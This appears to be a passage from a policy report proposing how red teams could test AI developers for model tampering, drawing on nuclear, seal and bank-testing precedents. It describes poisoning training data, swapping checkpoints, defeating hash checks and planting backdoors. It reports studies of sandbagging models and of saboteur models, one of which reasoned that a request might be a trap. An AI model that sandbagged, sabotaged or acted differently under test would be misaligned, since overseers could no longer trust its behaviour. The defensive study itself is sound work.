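The team put about 15% of its 289 defeats in the fourth grade because it knew of no method that would detect them. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that nobody can rule out such a method. The grades would still be useful in a test of AI developers, because they would separate carelessness, such as missing a swapped file that a hash comparison would have caught, from a failure to detect poison like Phantom Transfer, which nobody yet knows how to do.

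*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) proposes "anti-evidence" seals as a better design than ordinary ones. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the attacker time to remove it. An anti-evidence seal stores information from the start that shows nobody has opened it, and erases that information as soon as somebody does. The attacker then has no sign of tampering to remove and cannot recreate the erased information. A signed hash offers similar protection, because an intruder cannot forge one for an altered checkpoint.

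Attackers can also bypass the seal. Johnston's list includes changing the recorded serial number, tampering with the device that reads the seal, and planting a defect in the seal before anyone uses it. Someone attacking an AI developer could similarly alter the list of approved hashes, disable the software that checks them, or poison the model before staff sign it. If the red team only swapped files, the test would not cover any of these attacks.

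### Detecting diversion with a set probability

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors work from records kept by the operators they are checking, who may be dishonest. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a diversion, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. If the records show missing material as still present, inspectors can discover this only by taking their own measurements.

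They cannot measure everything, so they decide in advance how likely they want to be to detect a diversion of a given size. That size is usually one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Common targets for the probability of detection are 20%, 50% and 90%. The glossary gives a formula for the number of items to check:

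n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items in the store, D is the number with missing material, and β is the acceptable chance of checking none of those D items. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, so somebody who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, the inspectors set β to 0.1 and check 44 cans. For a 50% chance they check 16, and for a 20% chance they check six.

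The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false can whenever they pick one. But a thief could take 80 grams from every can, leaving each one 4% short, and a crude instrument might not register the difference. The probability of detection therefore depends on both picking a false item and recognising it. A thief can also steal without falsifying the records and hope that the loss looks like measurement error. An attacker who hides a small edit among the rounding differences between two training runs relies on the same kind of uncertainty.

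More sensitive tests raise more false alarms, so the agency also sets an acceptable false-alarm probability beforehand, typically around 1%.

Inspectors also need to detect a diversion in time, and how quickly depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium in metal form, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Material that could be converted sooner needs more frequent checks.

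Model tampering has no obvious equivalent of a significant quantity. Making a bomb takes kilograms of nuclear material, but a tiny edit to a model or a few hundred documents in its training data can plant a backdoor. If an intruder has altered a single checkpoint, the developer must test 90% of its checkpoints to have a 90% chance of including the altered one. That is practical only with a quick test, such as a hash check.

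A big advantage of a planted test over real inspections is that a referee can count how many changes the defender missed, because the red team knows how many it made. The agency cannot count the diversions its inspectors have missed, because only the diverters know about them. It instead calculates its chance of detecting a diversion from assumptions about the diverter and the instruments.

### Integrity objectives in tests of banks

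European financial authorities test banks by having a team of professionals, called a red team, attack the banks' live computer systems. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run these tests, and financial firms can use it to meet a legal testing requirement in the European Union. Outside specialists first study who might attack the bank and how. The red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks.

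The bank sets at least one "flag", or objective, for each system in the test and specifies whether it concerns confidentiality, integrity or availability. A red team's objective can therefore be to alter data rather than steal it. For example, an integrity flag might be to gain the ability to change payment instructions.

A small control team inside the bank and a test manager from the financial authority know about the test, but the bank's defenders do not. The control team can halt the test at any time. This arrangement avoids the artificial alertness that Johnston and Garcia complained about and gives the red team someone to call before it does anything dangerous.

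Attackers could do harm by altering data in a bank's live systems, so the framework tells banks to confirm beforehand that they can back up and restore those systems. Contracts with the red team must forbid "uncontrolled modification" of information. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the red team to explain how it will log all its actions, and suggests that the team may need to contact the control team before trying to capture a flag.

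The guidance does not specify how the red team must prove that it has reached an integrity flag. Since the contracts forbid only uncontrolled changes, the two sides could presumably agree on a harmless one, such as altering a dummy account. The red team could also show that it had the access needed to alter a real account, without altering it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires the attackers and defenders to hold a joint exercise within ten weeks of the end of the attack. This exercise can cover what the live test had to leave out, including actions that were too risky to try on a live system.

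A red team that stops once it has permission to change the bank's data proves that it could have done so, but not that the bank would have missed the change. The red team's log can show whether the defenders noticed the break-in, but not whether an accountant would have caught a false balance the next morning, because no balance was changed. Changing a dummy account and leaving it changed would test both, provided the bank's usual checks cover that account.

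A TIBER-EU test of a bank has no pass or fail result. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the red team lists which flags it reached, which it did not, and the routes it tried. The test manager also signs an attestation, but it confirms only that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure.

### What carries over to AI developers

| Precedent | What counts as failure | Who knows what happened | Can it score an unnoticed change? |
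|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exercises | Simulated loss of a whole target set | Inspectors and the people who control the exercise | No, because reaching the equipment is enough |
| Seal tests | An attacker opens and restores a seal without the inspector noticing | The attackers, and in rigorous tests the people who designed them | Yes, if the inspectors do not know which seals are false |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors miss the diversion of a significant quantity, or detect it too late | Possibly only the diverter | Only as a calculated probability |
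| Bank tests | No overall failure; the report lists flags reached | The red team, the control team and the test manager | Partly, since logs show whether defenders noticed the break-in |

The nuclear rules are the best model for separate failure conditions. A government could assume the same attackers for theft and tampering, but test for each separately and give two verdicts. Some developers might need only one of the tests. The developer of an open model is in much the same position as the operator of a power reactor, who has to guard against sabotage but not against the theft threat that the commission defines.

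The idea of a target set is also useful because an intruder may have to both change a checkpoint file and defeat the hash check to get the altered version into service. If the red team changes the file but the check stops the server from loading it, the developer has protected the target set and should not fail the test.

Seal testing is the better guide to what should count as a failure, because an attacker defeats a seal only by escaping notice. The Los Alamos figures also show the danger of letting attackers decide whether they went unnoticed. An AI test needs a record of every planted change, made when the change is planted and held by someone outside both teams. Without it, a red team could exaggerate its success, and a developer could claim that an ordinary bug it had found was the planted change. A referee would still need a way to turn that record into a score.

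The deadline for detecting tampering should follow the safeguards principle and depend on how soon the change could do harm. If a checkpoint goes into service tomorrow, the developer has until then to discover that someone has altered it, but has longer if the checkpoint will first go through another month of training.

Johnston and the ECB would both be wary of treating the results as a pass-or-fail verdict. Johnston argues that a seal can't pass a vulnerability assessment any more than a person can pass an IQ test, and that an assessment that finds no weaknesses is worthless. This view has some merit, since people who expect to be punished for weaknesses have a reason to hide them. But a government deciding whether a site may hold a dangerous model needs a verdict. The nuclear commission gives one but keeps the consequences mild, as a plant that fails gets a low-grade finding and another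 exercise.

An AI test would also need a verdict of "indeterminate". It would be wrong to record a pass if somebody tipped off the defenders, or a failure if a routine retraining run erased the planted change before they had a fair chance to find it. The nuclear rules require follow-up after every indeterminate exercise, and a repeat if the exercise produced no usable data, so a nuclear plant cannot escape scrutiny by spoiling the test.

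## How can a test score tampering that nobody noticed?

A referee can score a change that the developer missed if the red team recorded it at the time and the developer later had to say whether anything was wrong. Current proposals for testing AI developers leave out both steps. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government exercises that would give red teams generous access at first and less in each later round, to find the weakest defences that still catch them, but propose no rule for counting the changes that defenders miss. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot whose success would be judged partly on the "efficacy of the data poisoning efforts", but it doesn't define efficacy.

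The scoring method below is therefore a new proposal, and nobody has tried it on an AI developer. Some of its parts come from earlier tests. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, kept an answer key that the competing teams could not see. The clean decoys come from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. The indeterminate verdict comes from nuclear exercises. The sealed record, the compulsory statement and the way they fit together are new. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

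### The sealed record and the developer's statement

The test has five steps:

1. The referee lists the checkpoints and datasets that the test covers, and draws lots to decide which ones the red team will alter.
2. The red team makes the changes. For each one it lodges a dated entry with the referee, giving the item's hash before and after, what changed and how to undo it.
3. The referee confirms that each change is really there and keeps the record hidden from the defender.
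4. When the detection window closes, the developer states whether each item on the list is sound, altered or uncertain, and gives its evidence.
5. The referee opens the record and compares it with the statement.

Choosing at random which items to tamper with stops the red team from picking only those that nobody watches. A team that has to break in will alter whatever it can reach, so random selection works only if the team starts with access, as Banerjee and Aarne propose for their machine-learning specialists.

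"Sound" has to mean that nobody made an unauthorised change to the item, or to the data and code that produced it, at any time during the window. If a file only had to match its approved hash, a developer could truthfully call a poisoned model sound.

| Developer's answer | The red team altered the item | The red team left the item alone |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Detection | False alarm |
| Sound | False assurance | Correct clearance |
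| Uncertain, or no answer | Miss | Unresolved |

Silence about an altered item counts as a miss, so a developer can't avoid a bad score by saying nothing. Saying that an altered item is sound also counts as a miss, but the referee should report it separately, because a developer who wrongly believes a checkpoint is sound will use it, while one who is uncertain can hold it back.

The request for a statement could give the test away. CISA (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes its SILENTSHIELD assessments, in which a red team simulates a long attack by a foreign state without notice, partly to measure how long an intruder could stay on the network. An AI developer suddenly asked to vouch for 20 checkpoints would know that something was going on. The developer should therefore make the same statement on a fixed schedule, such as before every release, whether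 or not a test is under way. The referee should also note when the developer found each change. Finding a change on the second day through routine monitoring is better than finding it on the last day in a search prompted by the deadline.

The developer must give evidence because otherwise it could just guess. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, the referee graded the defenders' evidence for each accusation on a seven-point scale, and the defenders needed at least four points to win outright. In a security test, a mismatched hash or a log entry showing who changed a dataset would be good evidence.

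The referee could ask for probabilities instead of plain answers, but TrojAI's experience shows that it would then need to choose the scoring rule carefully. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, the penalty for giving it a 90% chance of having a backdoor is 2.3 points. The penalty rises to 4.6 points at 99% and is infinite at 100%. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

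That suits a research contest but is a poor basis for judging a site. A developer who gave every altered checkpoint a 52% chance of having been tampered with, and every clean one 51%, would score perfectly and still not know which to release. Yes-or-no answers are better because the developer has to decide whether to use the checkpoint.

### Three rules for failure

The comparison shows what the developer noticed, but the referee also needs to know what counts as failure. There are three plausible rules:

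- Under an access rule, the site fails if the red team gains the ability to write to a checkpoint, a dataset or training code that the test covers.
- Under a persistence rule, the site fails if an unauthorised change is still in place when the detection window closes and the developer has not reported it.
- Under a release rule, the site fails if an altered model passes the checks that come before release.

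Suppose a developer plans to release a model after a 30-day detection window, and the red team starts with an ordinary engineer's account. The team makes harmless, recognisable changes, called markers, that stand in for damaging ones.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The red team gains write access to stored checkpoints and post-training data |
| 5 | It replaces an approved checkpoint with a marked copy |
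| 6 | It adds marked examples to a dataset |
| 9 | A server refuses to load the swapped checkpoint because its hash is wrong, and staff restore the original |
| 12 | The developer trains a new checkpoint on the marked dataset |
| 30 | The developer reports the swap, but states that the dataset and the new checkpoint are sound |
| 31 | The release team rejects the new checkpoint because its programming scores have fallen, for a reason unrelated to the marker |

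The site fails under the access rule on day 3 and under the persistence rule on day 30. It passes under the release rule, but only by luck. Small changes to the story alter the verdict:

| What happens | Access rule | Persistence rule | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise goes as described | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The red team swaps the checkpoint but leaves the dataset alone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
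| The new checkpoint has normal programming scores, so the developer releases it | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The red team never gets inside, but publishes marked text that the developer collects, trains on and misses before releasing the model | Pass | Fail | Fail |

#### The access rule

An access rule is the easiest to apply, because the referee can check the red team's access without asking what the developer noticed. But because the rule ignores detection, it doesn't distinguish a good defender from a bad one. In August 2026 CISA tested two organisations. The security company Aviatrix reports that the red team took full control of both networks, but that one organisation detected nothing while the other contained threats within 2 to 20 minutes. The trade publication GRC Report adds that the first organisation's security staff were still unaware of the attackers after they had moved well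 beyond their first foothold. Both organisations would fail under an access rule.

The rule also works badly for insiders, because an engineer whose job includes editing datasets has write access from the first day. The referee would have to fail every developer or leave insiders out of the test. The rule doesn't cover poisoned data on the public web either, as the last row of the table shows.

A developer could game an access rule by locking the storage that the test covers and leaving its working copies open. It could also stop all changes to its models until the red team left. The referee can reduce both problems by adding working copies to the list and checking that normal work continues.

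#### The persistence rule

The persistence rule depends most directly on whether the developer noticed. Its main weakness is that it treats a change found on day 29 the same as one found on day 5, even if the developer trained three more models in between. The rule could also fail a site over a change to an old checkpoint that nobody will use again. The test should therefore cover only versions that the developer might deploy or train further, and the window for noticing a change to each one should close before its next use.

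A developer could game this rule by restoring every checkpoint from a backup just before the window closed, which would erase a swap that nobody had noticed. Regular restoration is a real defence if it happens before anyone uses the swapped checkpoint, so the site could reasonably pass in that case. But the swap would still count towards the miss rate, because the developer's statement covers the whole window and the developer would have no evidence that anything had happened.

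If a developer misses the tampering, the referee could also end the test with deliberately conspicuous changes. CISA (2023) did something similar when its red team tried to provoke a response from an organisation with mature defences, which still never detected the team. If the developer misses a small edit to a dataset but notices when half the file is missing, the referee knows roughly how large a change the developer can detect.

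#### The release rule

The release rule comes closest to measuring harm to customers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes a similar condition for research contests, in which the red team wins if its model avoids detection and misbehaves in deployment. A test with harmless markers produces no misbehaviour, so the referee can check only whether the model avoided detection.

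A release rule misses most sabotage, since a model that someone has made worse may never be good enough to release. It also comes too late for models that developers use internally. An altered model could spend weeks writing code and filtering data for its successor before anyone considered releasing it.

The developer could cheat by rejecting every model during the test and approving the same models afterwards. It could also adjust its release checks to look for markers from earlier tests. Forethought suggests "freezing" the defenders' methods while the red team looks for an attack that beats them. A government test could similarly require the developer to submit its release checks to the referee beforehand, so that it could not change them during the test.

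Forethought also considers letting defenders win without detecting the poison if their controls stop the deployed model from doing harm. This makes sense in research, because such controls may be the only defence against a backdoor that nobody can find. It would not work with a harmless marker, which leaves the controls no harm to stop.

The persistence rule is the best basis for a tampering verdict. The referee should still report results under the other two rules, because they show how the red team got in and how far its changes went.

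### Why some rounds must contain no tampering

Like a seal test, this test needs some untouched items, so that the developer can't succeed by calling everything altered. It also needs some rounds in which the red team changes nothing. If every round contained tampering, the developer would know to keep searching until it found some, whereas in ordinary work it first has to decide whether there is anything to find.

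Suppose the red team alters 10 of 20 checkpoints, and the defender flags 8 of the altered ones and 5 of the clean ones. Catching 80% of the altered checkpoints this way is weak evidence that the defender can detect tampering, because someone who flagged 13 of the 20 at random would catch at least 8 of the altered ones about 17% of the time. If the defender had flagged the same 8 and no clean ones, someone flagging 8 at random would match that result only about once in 2,800 tries.

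The false alarms would matter even more in practice, because real tampering is presumably rare. If one of 1,000 checkpoints were altered, a defender with these rates would have an 80% chance of catching it but would also raise about 500 false alarms, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Taylor and colleagues showed that clean decoys can easily mislead a capable team. They were studying sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. Their red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were clean, but one overused double negatives and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

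To win, the defenders had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each clean model no more than 50%. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They had given all three clean models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and they wrote that only one model was fit for deployment, which was a sandbagging model. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

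The contest also shows how to make the items fair. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when it received the password, which proved that it was underperforming without it. The clean models were not allowed to score more than 5 points below the models they came from. Without that limit, a clean model might have learned to hide its abilities without anyone knowing, and a correct accusation would have counted as a false alarm.

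According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's evaluators made their models as accurate as possible because ordinary flaws can look like backdoors. The programme produced 19,264 models for its tests, and about half had backdoors.

In a test of a working developer, the clean rounds should include normal events that look suspicious, such as a compressed copy with a new hash or an engineer's late correction to a dataset. Without such events, the clean rounds would be too easy. The referee should score only the final statement, because staff who raise an alarm about a normal event, investigate it and withdraw the alarm before the window closes have done their job.

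### How much a small test can show

A developer who catches every change in a short test may still miss many real ones. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains to surgeons who report operations without serious complications how to calculate the highest complication rate consistent with that record. The same calculation works for missed changes.

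Suppose the developer has some fixed chance m of missing any one change. Its chance of catching that change is 1 − m, so its chance of catching all n changes is (1 − m)^n. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a perfect result becomes. The upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test includes five changes, a developer who misses about 45% of changes would still catch all five about once in 20 tests. A perfect score therefore cannot rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence.

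| Changes made, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They concluded that a small series provides hardly any evidence about safety.

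If the developer catches 9 out of 10 changes instead of all 10, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 26% to 39%. To show a miss rate below 5% despite one miss, it would need 93 trials instead of 59. By the same formula, a developer that raises no false alarms in 10 clean rounds could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

#### Independent trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so catching one change doesn't affect the developer's chance of catching the next. A red team could easily break this assumption. If it swapped 59 checkpoints in one night and the same hash check caught them all, the formula would give an upper bound of 5%, but the test would have shown only that one check was working that night. Counted as a single trial, the test gives an upper bound of 95%. The changes should therefore differ in method and timing, and fall under different staff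 and systems.

#### Attacks like those in the test

A low miss rate also applies only to attacks like the ones the red team tried. Suppose the red team swaps 50 checkpoints and poisons 9 datasets, and the developer catches everything. The 59 trials together give an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate, but the 9 poisoned datasets alone give an upper bound of 28%. The 28% figure matters more if poisoning is harder to detect, because a real attacker can choose poisoning every time. The referee should publish a separate rate for each kind of attack and each level of starting access.

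Another problem is that a developer can learn a test that is repeated. TrojAI let teams submit detectors roughly every 12 hours, so teams could adjust their detectors until they scored well on the hidden models. The evaluators kept another set of models in reserve to check for this. A government red team should likewise hold back some methods and markers for later tests.

#### The cost of enough trials

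A hash check takes little time, so 59 trials are realistic, though making them independent would take some planning. A deep audit takes far longer. The defenders in the sandbagging contest spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, auditing 59 altered models and 59 clean ones would take 5,664 hours, or about three years' work for one person. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a statistical guarantee based on one team of defenders and ten models, including those from a practice game. A tampering test could thus put a tight upper bound on how often a developer misses swapped files, but probably not on how often it misses subtle poisoning.

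#### The bound is not an estimate

The 26% miss rate is an upper bound, not an estimate of how many changes the developer probably misses. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. They recommend Bayesian statistics, which combine the result with what people already know. For example, five successful trials of a hash check are more reassuring than the 45% bound suggests, because engineers have good reason to expect a working check to catch every altered file. Five successes against hidden poison deserve more suspicion, because researchers have found poison that gets past every filter they tried.

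The starting assumption is hard to agree on. After ten catches out of ten, one common assumption used to represent ignorance gives an estimated miss rate of 8.3%, and another gives 4.5%. A developer and a regulator would have reasons to prefer different assumptions. The referee should therefore publish the counts and the bound, and let the people who decide what to do about them take into account what else they know.

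### When the verdict should be indeterminate

The referee should discard trials in which the red team recorded the wrong file or its change never took effect, as well as those spoiled by a tip-off or by routine retraining. For example, if later training removed a marker from a model, the altered training data would still be there to find, so the referee could score the developer's statement about the dataset but not its statement about the model.

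Discarding one trial is usually better than discarding the whole test. If the red team plans ten changes, the referee discards two, and the developer catches the other eight, the upper bound on the miss rate is 31%, instead of the 26% it would be if the developer had caught all ten. The result is less precise but still usable. The whole verdict should be indeterminate if the remaining trials are too few to meet the standard the government set beforehand, or if the same problem affected all of them.

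Scoring is hardest when a developer reports tampering that is not in the sealed record, because the report could be a false alarm or a sign of a real attack. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team that found a web shell, a hidden tool for controlling a server, while looking for a way into an organisation's network. The web shell had been there since before the test. After a simulated attack, CISA's SILENTSHIELD team works with defenders to separate its own activity from other events, which CISA says can reveal unexpected behaviour or a possible real intruder.

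The red team's dated entries make this separation possible. The referee should investigate an unexplained report before calling it a false alarm, and pause the test if there seems to be a real intruder. If the report is right, the developer has found something more important than a marker and should not lose points.

A developer who expected to fail would prefer an indeterminate verdict. It could, for instance, rebuild its storage in the middle of the test and call this routine maintenance. The test should therefore be repeated promptly, at the developer's expense if it caused the problem. An answer of "uncertain" must not make the verdict indeterminate, because being unable to tell is the weakness that the test is meant to measure.

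Running out of time should also count as a miss. The defenders in the sandbagging contest had no time to train one of the clean models or to check the second sandbagging model on the test where it underperformed. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have judged both models correctly if they had done so. That is a good reason to give defenders a realistic amount of time, but a real attacker would not wait for the developer to finish checking.

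### Finding every affected version and restoring a sound one

Detecting a change is only the start of repairing the damage. In the worked exercise, the marked dataset went into a new checkpoint. Suppose the developer also made a compressed copy of that checkpoint and used it to write training text for another model. Four items would then be affected: the dataset, the checkpoint, the compressed copy and the second model. A developer who reported only the dataset and the checkpoint would have identified half of them.

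The referee can measure this as the share of affected versions the developer identifies before the window closes. The sealed record shows where the tampering began, but the referee also has to trace which later versions it affected. Complete provenance records would make this much easier. If the developer's records are incomplete, the referee can search later versions for the marker, though a model without it could still be affected.

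A developer with poor records could protect itself by declaring every later version unsafe. It would then identify all the affected versions but might throw away months of good work. The referee should therefore also count the sound versions that the developer discards.

The other measure is whether and how quickly the developer restored a sound version. For a swapped checkpoint, the referee only has to compare the restored file's hash with the original. For a poisoned dataset, the developer has to remove the poison and retrain from the last checkpoint saved before the poison was used. Deleting the marker from the finished model should not count, because a developer facing a real backdoor would not know which part to delete.

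If no clean version survives, the developer may have to try to remove the backdoor from the model itself. TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

If a repair reduces a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 18%, it removes 80% of the attack. If the model's accuracy also falls from 80% to 76%, the model keeps 95% of its accuracy, so the fidelity score is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Among the entries Reese and colleagues show from a round on large language models, the best scored 0.52.

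Fidelity is useful for comparing repair methods, but it is too weak a standard for passing the test. A backdoor that works 18% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can try it repeatedly. A developer should get credit for restoring a sound version only if it returns to a clean copy or retrains from one.

The developer must also close the route the red team used. Once the developer says it has finished, the referee can let the red team try the same change from the same account again.

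## How could the test be run without harming a real model?

A red team that alters a model to test its developer could ruin the model or leave behind a change that reaches customers. Most of the danger comes from altering things the developer will go on to use, so the test's designers have to decide which parts can be run on copies and which must be run on live systems.

### The proposed government programme

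Banerjee and Aarne have the most developed plan. They want the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to run the test in two parts. In the first, intelligence-community teams would attack a developer's data stores, computing clusters and development pipelines. In the second, specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with some access and try to corrupt a model.

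One or two large companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year the government could make the tests compulsory for developers with large federal contracts and for those it designates as critical infrastructure. The first volunteers may well be the companies most confident in their security, so the pilot could make the industry's security look better than it is.

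The specialist firms would start with full access to the systems, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and would lose some of these advantages in each later round. Forethought suggests the opposite order for research contests, with attackers getting more access until they succeed. For example, they could be allowed to insert large amounts of poisoned data at any point in training, or to inspect the half-trained model.

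Giving the red team generous access from the start exposes weaknesses sooner, which suits a pilot. But a team that has read a data filter's code can't forget it, so any later round that assumes an attacker without that knowledge needs a new team. Starting with little access and increasing it avoids this problem and shows how much access an attacker needs. That order would be better for a government that wants a verdict about a particular class of attacker.

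### What Eligible Receiver 97 tested

The precedent for this programme, Eligible Receiver 97, was partly live and partly simulated. According to Security Magazine, the attack on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight US cities was a tabletop game that provided the scenario for a real intrusion into the computers of US Pacific Command. The whole exercise took four days. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes newly declassified documents that show a third phase of mock terror attacks and hostage seizures. The red team's chief targeting officer recalled that the team had the defenders "on the run by the third day", having used only about 30% of its planned attacks.

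The organisers could therefore carry out real attacks on military networks without cutting off anyone's electricity. An AI test could divide live and simulated attacks in a similar way, but the precedent supports only the first half of Banerjee and Aarne's programme. The intruders seriously degraded command systems, which was hard to miss, so the exercise didn't test whether the defenders would notice a subtle change.

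### Replica pipelines

Banerjee and Aarne would keep the attacks on models away from production systems, because an attack on a real training run could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. The specialist firms would work on isolated clusters, with replicas of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne concede that replicas are less realistic, and they aren't confident that the replicas are realistic enough.

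The red team can plant damaging behaviour in a replica because nobody will use the model. Auditors then have a real backdoor to look for. But staff working on a replica know it isn't the product, and its permissions and alarms may differ from those on the live system.

Size is another difficulty. A full replica of a leading developer's training run would cost as much as the run itself, while a small one is affordable but can give misleading results. In the pre-training experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same attack worked far more often on larger models, so its failure on a small replica would be weak evidence that it would fail on a full-size model.

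Testers can reproduce post-training more faithfully because they can start from a copy of the real model. But putting that copy on a test cluster that is less secure than the developer's production systems would make the model easier to steal.

### Tests on live systems

Testers can also use the live systems without planting anything dangerous in them. Each way of doing this leaves out part of a real attack:

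| Method | What testers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Replica pipeline | Whether a damaging attack works, and whether auditors find it | Whether staff would notice it on the real systems |
| Marker in live storage | Whether anyone notices an unauthorised change, and how soon | Whether a damaging change would be equally easy to notice |
| Altered copy in the release process | Whether the release checks stop it | Whether an intruder could have put it there |
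| Known-bad samples in incoming data | How much of a familiar kind of poison the filters stop | Whether they stop unfamiliar poison, and what any that gets through would do |

#### Markers in live storage

The simplest way to mark a checkpoint is to change one weight by the smallest amount the file format allows. The model behaves practically the same, but the file no longer passes a hash check. This tests whether the developer checks its files, but not whether its auditors can find a backdoor.

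The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests giving real models "innocuous sleeper agent code-words". For example, a model might answer a secret phrase with a harmless sentence. This is a working backdoor, so auditors have something to find. But it is riskier than changing one weight, because the extra training may affect other behaviour, and models built on the altered checkpoint may inherit the response. Red teams should plant code words only in copies that the developer can withdraw.

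IFP also wants its test poisoning to be "benign but detectable", which leaves open who should be able to detect it. If the marker is an odd string that any text search would find, the developer could detect the test poisoning much more easily than a real attacker's.

#### Altered copies in the release process

The referee could submit an altered model to the release staff among the ordinary candidates. This would test the release controls that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, which include a log of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

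Anthropic has tried something similar on itself. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026), the company's researchers trained three versions of an internal model to harm its work and audited them alongside two harmless models. People and automated tools together identified all three saboteurs with more than 97% confidence.

This is encouraging, but the researchers called the models "overt" saboteurs, and a narrow backdoor would be harder to find. Three catches out of three are also compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, by the formula for a perfect score. The saboteurs misbehaved only when Anthropic used them internally, so a review limited to how a model treats customers would have missed them. Developers should put models through the same checks before internal use.

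A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In a transcript Anthropic published, somebody claiming emergency authority pressed a saboteur to deploy a model immediately. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned both its goal of sabotage and the possibility that the request was a trap.

#### Known-bad samples

To test a data filter, the referee can add known-bad samples to the incoming data and collect any that get through before training begins. The collection step has to be reliable. If the referee sends in 1,000 poisoned documents, the filter catches 900, and the collection step fails, the other 100 go into training. Three such failures would let in more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor. Giving each sample a different trigger should make the model less likely to learn any of the triggers.

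Adding samples at the filter doesn't show whether the developer would have collected them from the web. To find out, the red team would have to publish them, but then developers who hadn't agreed to take part might collect them too. A website that shows the samples only to the participating developer's crawler would reduce this risk.

### When two teams each test half an attack

Splitting the exercise lets each team do what it is good at, but two successful halves don't necessarily make a successful attack.

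Suppose the intelligence team gains write access to a dataset in 5 of 10 attempts. The specialist firm, which is given write access at the start, plants a backdoor unnoticed in 5 of its 10 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives the whole attack a 25% chance of success, but only if both teams had the same kind of access. If the intelligence team never kept its access for more than an hour and the firm needed a week, the whole attack would have failed every time.

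Both halves of the test also miss some alarms that a real intruder might trigger. The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* had to run some of the target models thousands of times to find their small edits. An intruder who did this on a developer's own machines might well attract attention. But the specialist firm works on a replica, where nobody is watching for intruders, and the intelligence team has no reason to run the model.

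The opposite mistake is also possible, because both teams might fail separately when a combined team would have succeeded. For instance, intruders who copied the code of a data filter could have told the specialists how to write poisoned data that gets past it.

The referee can narrow this gap by recording exactly what access the intruders gained, how long they had it, and which alarms they set off. The specialist firm would then start with only that access. A joint team should also carry out a few complete attacks on the live systems, planting a harmless marker instead of a backdoor. These attacks would probably be too few to estimate a miss rate, but they could show that the two halves of the test work together.

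Some attacks involve only one of the two halves. Poisoning public data requires no break-in. Forethought treats replacing a deployed model as purely a problem of information security, and in January 2026 it suspected that leading companies could not reliably prevent such a replacement. The intelligence team could test this second attack by itself, from the break-in to swapping the file for a marked copy.

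### Why pre-training is hard to test

Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how a red team should test the poisoning of pre-training data. The planted behaviour might disappear in post-training, or survive and be so hard to remove that the developer has to restart the training run, which they call "financially catastrophic".

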